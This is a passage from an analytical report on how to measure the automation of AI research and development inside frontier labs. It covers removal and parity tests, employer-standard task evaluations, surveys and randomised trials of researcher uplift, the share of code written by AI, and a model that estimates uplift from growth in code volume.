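Cotra describes her 25% test as somewhat beyond parity, but the gap could be large. Suppose a company would progress at a rate of 40 with only staff, 60 with only AI, and 300 with both. It has reached parity, but firing the staff would still cut progress by 80%. The losses from removing staff and from removing AI can add up to more than 100% because people and AI make each other much more productive.

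A company could even pass the removal test before reaching parity. If the supply of chips almost entirely determined its pace, it might progress at a rate of 100 with both staff and AI, 80 without AI and 76 without staff. It would pass the test because neither kind of labour would make much difference.

The removal test handles several of the hard cases well. A model that cannot notice failed experiments would soon make errors that nobody was there to catch. An hour of human supervision a day would count as a human contribution, and removing it would affect the rate of progress. The test still applies when the job changes, because it does not rely on a list of tasks. But it does not account for the cost of the AI unless the evaluator also limits how much the company may spend on it.

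The great disadvantage of this test is that no company will fire its researchers to run it. Cotra expects even adequacy to be hard to spot, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could only just do it. In April 2026 she thought that agents left to run a company's research would probably get stuck and stop making progress within weeks, but she would not have been very surprised to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years, and parity perhaps a couple of years after that.

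A company could run a small version of the experiment by giving one project to agents for two months, with no human help, and a similar project to an ordinary team. This would test whether agents can make progress alone on a project people chose, but not how they would choose the next twenty projects. The agents would also still be using tools that people elsewhere in the company maintained.

| Definition | What an evaluator could observe | What she would have to estimate |
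|---|---|---|
| Does most of a junior's tasks | Success on a sample of real tasks | Whether the sample covers the job |
| Does a junior's whole job | Results of giving the model a junior's assignments and supervision for several months | Whether it would do as well in other teams |
| Is worth its price | Cost of the model and of supervising it | Value of the work; future prices |
| Adequacy | Whether agents make progress on an isolated project | Whether they could keep a whole company's research going |
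| Parity | Effect of taking AI away from some teams | Effect of losing AI, or all the staff, across the company |
| Removal test | Present rate of progress | Rate without technical staff |
| Supremacy | Whether human involvement makes particular projects worse | Whether that holds for the company as a whole |

Anthropic's current substitution condition covers the work of its entire research staff, done at a competitive cost. It has much the same problem as the removal test, because an evaluator can observe one junior researcher's job but would have to extrapolate from parts of a company to the whole.

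### Holding models to an employer's standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

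That does not mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues explain, the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For instance, they could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the comparison in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. This gap suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model does a job. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts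 and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model review its own work might not fix these problems.

No task passed, but this result understates what models can do because Epoch AI removes tasks that models can do. It dropped a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it always did this, models would fail every remaining task until they could do the whole job. The share of the original tasks that it has dropped would be a better measure of how much of the job models have taken over.

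Epoch AI also studies AI from the outside, so its tasks do not include training a frontier model. Still, AI researchers also plan experiments and interpret the results, and research-engineering suites mostly omit this work.

Models increasingly produce finished work that a client would accept. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These projects are mostly in fields such as design, video and architecture, and a client has already decided what to ask for. The index therefore shows that models are getting much better at completing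 assignments, but not that they can do a research job.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based the claim on its own measurements, and did not say what success rate it required or compare the system with human interns.

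OpenAI's definition sets a much lower bar than replacing an entry-level researcher, because a person defines the tasks and directs the work. A system could meet it without being able to manage long, ambiguous tasks or set priorities, which are the weaknesses Anthropic's staff identified in Opus 4.6.

OpenAI published some evidence about how much direction its agents need. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, excluding cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and tasks that would take a few days presumably need more intervention.

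OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) rightly treats this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday.

The intervention rate is more useful for judging whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher. OpenAI could record how many minutes of help its agents need for each day's worth of work and compare that with the help a new employee needs on similar assignments. If the two figures became similar for both well-defined tasks and ambiguous, week-long ones, that would be direct evidence that OpenAI's models were becoming able to replace junior researchers.

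## How much faster researchers work with AI

A model that needs a person's help can still make that person much faster. Anthropic's staff estimated this speedup, or uplift, at about 2x in November 2025 and about 12x a year later. But METR says it knows of only one study that compared such estimates with the same people's measured working times (METR, 2026). Participants in that study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

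### What counts as faster

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week designing experiments and interpreting the results, and AI doesn't help with either. A dashboard for exploring her data would be as useful to her project as two hours of that work, but it would take ten hours to build by hand, so she never builds one. Then a new model lets her build one in an hour. Four dashboards a week are worth having, so she now spends 4 hours a week on dashboards and 36 on experiments.

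Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 36 of them on experiments, which AI doesn't speed up, and 4 on dashboards, which she makes ten times as fast with AI. Without AI, the same work would have taken her 76 hours (36 + 4 × 10), so AI makes her 1.9 times as fast. But the 4 hours of dashboard work are worth only 8 hours of her old work. The whole week is therefore worth 44 hours of her old work (36 + 4 × 2), which makes her 1.1 times as productive.

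METR (2026) has names for the last three of these figures:

- Uplift on new tasks compares the time with and without AI for the tasks people choose once they have AI. Hers is 1.9.
- Uplift in value compares the worth of what people produce in the same time. Hers is 1.1.
- Uplift on old tasks compares the time with and without AI for the tasks people did before they had it. Hers is 1.

Uplift on new tasks is normally the highest of the three, and uplift on old tasks the lowest. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this order from a model of someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce the most value. Uplift on old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that takes less time with AI. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it counts the hours people would have needed for work they would never have attempted without AI.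 The order can fail to hold if people are wrong about where AI helps them, since they may then switch to the wrong tasks.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents and makes code changes. A document takes her an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours by hand and one with AI. The value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so she does best by splitting her time evenly between them. In an eight-hour day she used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change, and with AI she produces 4 of each. AI lets her do her old mix of tasks 1.67 times as fast and her new mix 3 times as fast, and it makes her day 2.24 times as valuable.

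If she spends a share *s* of her time on work that AI makes *k* times as fast, and values the two kinds of work in this way, the general formulas are:

- old tasks: 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)
- value: *k*^*s*
- new tasks: 1 − *s* + *sk*

The differences between the three figures grow as the model improves. If *s* is one half and the model writes code 100 times as fast, the uplift is just under 2 on old tasks, 10 in value and about 50 on new tasks. The same person could give any of these answers to a survey question that does not specify which tasks it is about.

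METR calls a job that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Agents can now finish some software projects that would take a person weeks, so they can seem to save an enormous amount of time even when nobody needed the software much.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The median respondent in METR's survey thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, both compared with having no AI. Compared with using the AI of a year earlier, the 2026 gain was therefore only about 1.5 times. OpenAI's High level also requires a comparison with earlier AI, because its baseline is from 2024.

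Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, because ten people have to coordinate and divide up the work.

### What staff report

Anthropic has published its staff's estimates of their own uplift from AI in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it surveyed fewer than 20 people. The forum post *wunan's shortform* quotes a summary by the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, which gives a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x for "power users". Wijk suspected that the figures were inflated. Heavy users also gain more from AI than most, so their median would overstate the uplift of the whole staff even if their estimates were accurate.

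The survey for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had 16 respondents. According to a comment on Redwood Research's post about uplift, their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times the productivity. Because the sample was so small, removing a single answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 2.15 times.

In April 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its workplace Slack about Claude Mythos Preview and reported a productivity uplift of about 4x. Redwood Research found it unclear what Anthropic meant by productivity. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. That is a very strong claim about value. If the staff were instead estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI, the 4x would be the uplift on new tasks,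 and the uplift in value could be far lower.

The figure of 12 comes from what Cotra calls "informal self-reports" by Anthropic staff about the company's internal models in autumn 2026. Her own estimate is that Anthropic's recent pace of progress would require an uplift of about 10, though she calls this estimate very uncertain.

The speedup that people report depends heavily on which tasks they have in mind. Another survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), asked about tasks that AI suits well. In it, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. These answers are weak evidence of how much time AI saves over a whole working week, because they leave out the tasks that AI does badly.

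METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, is the most careful of these about wording. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
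- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answers corresponded to uplifts of 1.4 to 2. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3. A higher figure for speed would be expected if people had moved towards tasks that AI speeds up, and METR was surprised that the gap was not wider.

Other patterns suggest that many people were guessing. Answers to the questions about months and about fractions differed noticeably, though they should match, since someone who would have needed two months should have produced half the value in one month. METR also expected people to give higher numbers for copies than for months, because copies have to coordinate, but it found no clear sign of this.

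METR looked closely at the seven people who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

METR's own employees reported the lowest uplift of any group. They knew of METR's earlier trial, in which developers misjudged their own speed, and this may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

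The sample was also far from random. METR recruited people through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. People who think a lot about AI tools were probably more likely to answer.

| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff | Uplift from Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean above 3x for power users |
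| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Uplift from Opus 4.6 | Mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of their work, against no AI | Medians 1.4x to 2x |
| February to April 2026 | The same 349 | Speed, against no AI | Median 3x |
| April 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | Uplift from Mythos Preview | About 4x |
| October 2026 (published) | Anthropic staff | Time saved on tasks that suit AI | 59% report 4x or more |
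| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally | Uplift from internal models | About 12x |

Some of the steep rise in Anthropic's figures is surely real, because its models improved a great deal over the year. But the sample and the way of asking also changed, so the increase from 2 to 12 does not show that uplift grew sixfold. METR asked its respondents the same question about two dates, and by their account uplift grew about one and a half times in the year to March 2026. However, they were recalling the earlier date a year later, and most did not work at a frontier developer.

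### The 2025 trial

A developer who does a task with AI can't know how long it would have taken her without it. A randomised trial therefore assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI. This makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so the difference in time is due to the AI.

METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects for $150 an hour. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on it, and they recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) (METR, 2026).

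The developers thought AI made them faster. METR puts their perceived uplift at about 32%, which corresponds to finishing a task in 24% less time. They actually took 19% more time, a difference of 43 percentage points.

The slowdown occurred with the AI tools of early 2025, among people who knew their code very well, and it is no guide to how a current model affects anyone. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* questions how far the result applied even then. It assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as the effects in medical and economic trials do. On that assumption, repeat trials with the same models could plausibly have found that developers took anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%.

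The evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up is less outdated, because they still cannot observe how long their work would have taken without it. But there is no reason to think that the error has stayed the same size. A developer may find it hard to tell a 20% gain from a 20% loss and still notice that a two-week job now takes an afternoon. Most of the experiments are also older than the surveys, as METR points out, so nobody knows how much people overestimate their gains in today's self-reports.

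### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR again randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, but now paid developers $50 an hour.

With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). The central estimates correspond to working about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include no effect.

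METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the true effect. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

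A trial can miss a large uplift entirely if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours each with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 2.8. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will show no uplift.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of this in the tasks that developers did submit. AI sped up these tasks by 6% overall, and by 12% where developers had expected it to help substantially. This suggests that developers could predict to some extent where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the estimate, but doesn't show by how much. Even the developer with the highest estimated gain was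 25% faster, far below the 2x and 4x in the surveys of the following months.

The tasks that remained in the study had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Some wrote more documentation or tests in one condition than in the other, so the work being compared was not the same. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and then could not say how long the first task had taken.

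Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive trial would both help with recruitment. METR has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI most would have even more reason not to take part. Trials also get harder to run as uplift grows. If AI makes staff four times as productive, a company that takes it away from 20 people for a month loses the equivalent of 60 months of one person's unaided work. If AI makes them 12 times as productive, the company loses 220 months.

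### Two models on one task

METR's most recent design avoids both problems, because all participants have AI and none of them choose their task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task similar to one of the RE-Bench environments. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

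Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 was available by July, so the two models came out at most about five months apart.

This is better evidence of a real gain than any of the surveys, because METR measured the results instead of asking people what they would have achieved with the other model. But it addresses a narrow question. The script has a clear goal and a running time that anyone can measure, and models are strongest at this kind of work. The fixed task kept participants from wasting time on a Cadillac task, but also from using the better model to attempt something more valuable. A single task also cannot show how much uplift varies across a researcher's job.

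The speed-up calculation may also overstate the newer model's advantage, as on TasteVal. Gains usually shrink towards the end of a task, so a slightly better result can count as hours saved. Counting only active human work also leaves out the time an agent runs by itself. That is reasonable when people are the scarce resource, but a project's calendar time could fall by a factor much smaller than 1.8.

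The pilot also does not give the uplift over no AI. The 1.8 is a measured speed-up on one optimisation task, while the 2.5 that Anthropic's staff reported for Opus 4.6 is an average of 16 people's impressions of their whole job, so multiplying the two to get 4.5 would not give a reliable estimate.

Repeating the experiment with more tasks would be fairly cheap. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a standing set of about 50 tasks that each take a person with AI an hour. Paying engineers to do them would cost about $10,000 for each new model, and paying experts in a field such as AI research would cost perhaps ten times as much. The proposal compares the measured times with estimates of how long the tasks would have taken someone without AI in 2022, so each result would again depend partly on judgement. METR's comparison of two models does not require those estimates, and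 a company could repeat it for every pair of successive models.

| Design | What it measures well | Main weakness | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about speed | How people feel about AI on current tasks | Includes tasks they would never have done by hand | Too high |
| Survey about value | Opinions about the quantity that matters most | People find it hard to imagine their work without AI | Probably too high |
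| Trial with self-chosen tasks | Time saved on real work | Developers and tasks that gain most drop out | Too low |
| Trial with a fixed task | Gain from one model over another | Covers only the work that the task represents | High or low, depending on the task |

### A survey fit for a threshold decision

Surveys are still worth running because they are cheap, can cover a whole company, and can include parts of the job that nobody has built a test for. But Anthropic has relied on its staff's opinions in deciding whether a model had reached a threshold, as in the 16-person survey about replacing a junior researcher. A survey used for that kind of decision has to meet a higher standard than a poll on Slack.

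A company should draw its sample at random from a full list of its research staff and publish the response rate. Suppose the median answer is 4 and people typically differ from it by a factor of 1.8. A random sample of 16 would put the staff's typical answer between about 3 and 5.3, and a sample of 130 between about 3.6 and 4.4. More respondents than that would add little, because the bias in their answers may be much larger than the remaining sampling error. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.6. If Anthropic's staff did the same, an answer of 4 would correspond to a true uplift of about 2.5, which is below both ranges.

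METR recommends also asking managers and people who study productivity inside the company how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. They are used to deciding whether a tool is worth its cost, and may be less swayed by how pleasant it is to use. But they may see only the finished work and not know how much of it came from AI, so it makes sense to ask the researchers too and investigate any large difference between the two groups' answers.

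The main question should be about value and should name the period and the comparison. METR does this when it asks how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For a policy with a fixed baseline, the question has to use that baseline. OpenAI could ask its researchers whether they would rather keep the new model, or go back to the AI tools of 2024 and have a good mid-career engineer as a full-time assistant. If most preferred the engineer, that would be evidence the model was below the High level, and the company would not have to convert anyone's answer into a multiple.

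Researchers could check respondents' judgement by asking them the same question again later. METR's median respondent predicted an uplift of 2.5 for March 2027. If that person reports 6 when the date arrives, either the models have improved faster than expected or the person is using the scale differently, and records of the work may show which.

Researchers can check survey answers against behaviour in several ways. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and employers get most of the benefit of faster work. It suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully. If a company chose those people at random, it could also compare their output with that of colleagues who kept AI.

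Records of working time are less disruptive. METR (2026) explains that calculating a real speed-up requires detailed logs or screen recordings that show how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves. In February 2026, METR used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's sessions with Claude Code to estimate an upper bound on their productivity gains. Transcripts are better suited to an upper bound than to a central estimate, because people give agents the tasks that agents do best. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Comparing each person's record with their survey answer would show whether those who report the largest gains are also those whose output has grown most.

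If people tend to overstate their uplift, a low survey average is fairly good evidence that uplift is low, but a high average is weak evidence that it is high. Surveys would then be more useful for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold than for showing that it has. This holds only if staff have no reason to give low answers. Staff in the 16-person survey did have a reason, because the form mentioned the safeguards at stake. An outside organisation could reduce this incentive by collecting answers anonymously and not telling staff what depends on them. The company should also decide beforehand what average would be too high to rule the threshold out.

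## What company activity data show

A developer also has records that don't depend on employees' impressions of their own speed. It can look up how much of its code AI wrote, how much code each engineer adds, how long agents run, what share of its chips they use, how much time people spend on review and how many researchers it employs. These records show how much work AI does inside the company, but estimating uplift from them requires further assumptions.

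### The share of code that AI writes

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, meaning added to the shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code came from other software, not from people.

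A high share of AI-written code does not imply a large speedup. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand, while an agent adds 900 lines of tests and logging that she would never have bothered with. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she gets her own work done no faster. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. The share also saturates, as a benchmark does, because once it reaches 95% it can hardly rise, however much the models improve.

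### Code per engineer

The amount of code per engineer has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in a baseline period, which Anthropic gives as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025, so the 2024 baseline is probably correct.

The figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it would fall if salespeople started adding a few lines each, even if no engineer had slowed down. This is plausible because OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what workers in business functions did with Codex, its coding agent.

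Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably would not have assigned someone to that work for four years, so the estimate describes uplift on a new task, which is normally higher than uplift in value.

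Code volume has also risen sharply outside the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Software is very unlikely to be improving fourteen times as fast.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that covers AI R&D work beyond writing code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic found Claude led about 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

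"Leads" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, at which the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work at level 5, which involves no humans, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

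The estimate is more informative than the share of code because it is not limited to programming. But the rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change, because a task counts fully once it reaches level 4 and not at all before that. If Claude had been doing 70% of the work on many tasks under close direction, a modest improvement could have raised all of them to level 4 within a few months. The result also depends on how much weight each task gets, since choosing the design of the next model matters far more than tidying a dataset. And because Claude assigned the levels to its own work, people should rate a random sample of the tasks as a check.

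A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that the fraction of work done by AI is not a very useful measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic's list of tasks comes from July 2026, so it may include work that staff took on only because Claude could do it. Claude could lead 26% of the work on that list and still have taken over a much smaller share of what staff did in 2024.

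OpenAI's closest figures cover tasks that agents finish alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November data, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. An average over all tasks would hide the large differences between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

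*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI handled the other 12% or so alone. The three companies count different things, so their figures can't be used to rank them. At all three, though, the share of code AI writes is far larger than the share of work it does with little or no human help.

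Records of working sessions can also show how well models judge what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments, in sessions from January to March 2026, when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance whether they are about to take a wrong turn, so the 64% result does not mean that they should let the model decide.

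### Agents, experiments and review

Agent use has grown very quickly. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* that Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering simultaneously that month. Like OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, these figures measure research inputs rather than outputs.

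The number of experiments is closer to an output. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without better agents.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. The amount of text grew for every type between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. That fraction probably understates how much the agents contribute to planning, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while its code takes thousands of lines.

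Requests for technical help may be a more trustworthy measure, because people have little reason to ask for less help just to make AI look good. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. The decline suggests that agents have relieved one bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much faster research goes as a result.

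Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic because there was much more code to review. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need 40 hours to review eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. In the company's test on past code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

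People see even less of what the agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. A fall in review time could mean that the models make fewer mistakes or that people have stopped looking for them. To tell which, a company also has to track the defects it finds later.

### What eight times the code implies about uplift

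Thomas Kwa of METR, who worked on its time-horizon study, has tried to estimate researchers' uplift from Anthropic's eightfold figure. He reasons that researchers could have spent the time AI saved them on something other than code, so if they chose to produce eight times as much code, the extra code was presumably worth their time.

Kwa makes four assumptions:

- A line of code today is as useful and as concise as a line from before 2025.
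- Researchers spent half of their time coding before they had AI.
- AI speeds up coding and nothing else.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

Let *C* be the amount of code a researcher produces and *N* the amount of other work, both set to 1 before AI. Let *a* be the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. In the simplest model, research output is *C*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*), which is highest when researchers divide their time as before, so *N* stays at 1 while *C* rises to 8. With *a* = 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

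This model fixes how easily code can take the place of other work. Kwa's more general version adds a parameter for this, σ. When σ is below 1, code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. When σ is above 1, code can partly replace thinking, as when a researcher tries 500 settings automatically instead of working out which five are promising. If AI makes an hour of coding *k* times as productive, the uplift *U* and the increase in code *M* are:

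U = (a × k^(σ − 1) + 1 − a)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = k^σ × U^(1 − σ)

Setting *M* to 8 and *a* to 0.5 gives the following results.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers shift time away from coding, so producing eight times the code takes an enormous speed-up, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers shift time towards coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

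The eightfold rise in code also rules out the most extreme bottleneck, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If that were the case, a researcher who spent half her time coding could at most double her other work, and therefore her code, even if coding came to take no time at all.

Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate somewhat. Kwa concluded that AI coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, with a reasonable central estimate of about 2.5 times.

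The choice of *a* matters much more than the choice of σ. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, the simplest model gives an uplift of 8^(1/3) = 2, and any smaller share gives less. Kwa set *a* to one half because that was roughly the median of what people consider reasonable, and regards it as quite uncertain.

### Objections to Kwa's estimate

Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa, mostly about the assumption that new code is as good as old code. If *a* is one half, an uplift of 2 requires four times as much useful code. The estimate therefore falls below 2 if more than half of today's code isn't useful.

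Some of the extra code is certainly padding. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Dividing the eightfold rise by a central value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which implies an uplift of 2.1. Kwa argues that padding cannot explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and newer models do not seem much wordier.

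Nate Rush of METR suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of what remains may have very little value. These two adjustments would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also doubts that any single metric can settle the question.

Kwa's model allows for extra code being worth less than earlier code. It fails only if people write code that is not worth their time, or write it for purposes other than research. Both seem likely to some degree. Working with agents can be fun, and companies publicise their code figures. One commenter on Kwa's analysis argues that most of the new code is for products such as Claude Code, which may help the business without speeding up research.

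Another commenter, who uses agents to write software, says that ideas are now the bottleneck. The commenter's team can test many more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa's model seems to rule out such a severe bottleneck, because researchers facing one would have moved to other work long before their code output rose eightfold. But this holds only if they don't write low-value code. If they do, their output could have risen eightfold despite a severe bottleneck, so the objection about low-value code strengthens the one about ideas.

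Anthropic could settle part of this question with little effort. One commenter proposes taking large samples of human and AI code and having a model delete every line the programs don't need. Comparing how much it deletes from each would show how much wordier AI code is. Anthropic could also count research code separately from product code. But even a reliable estimate would measure uplift rather than acceleration.

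### Fourteen proposed metrics

The metrics paper by Chan and colleagues, published in March 2026, proposes fourteen measurements of how far AI R&D is automated and whether people can still oversee it. It rates how feasible each one is and how sensitive the results would be. The table's last column lists the paper's warnings and other ways each metric could mislead.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | How it could mislead |
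|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI R&D tests | High | Low | Company publishes only the results it likes |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Choice of tasks favours one group |
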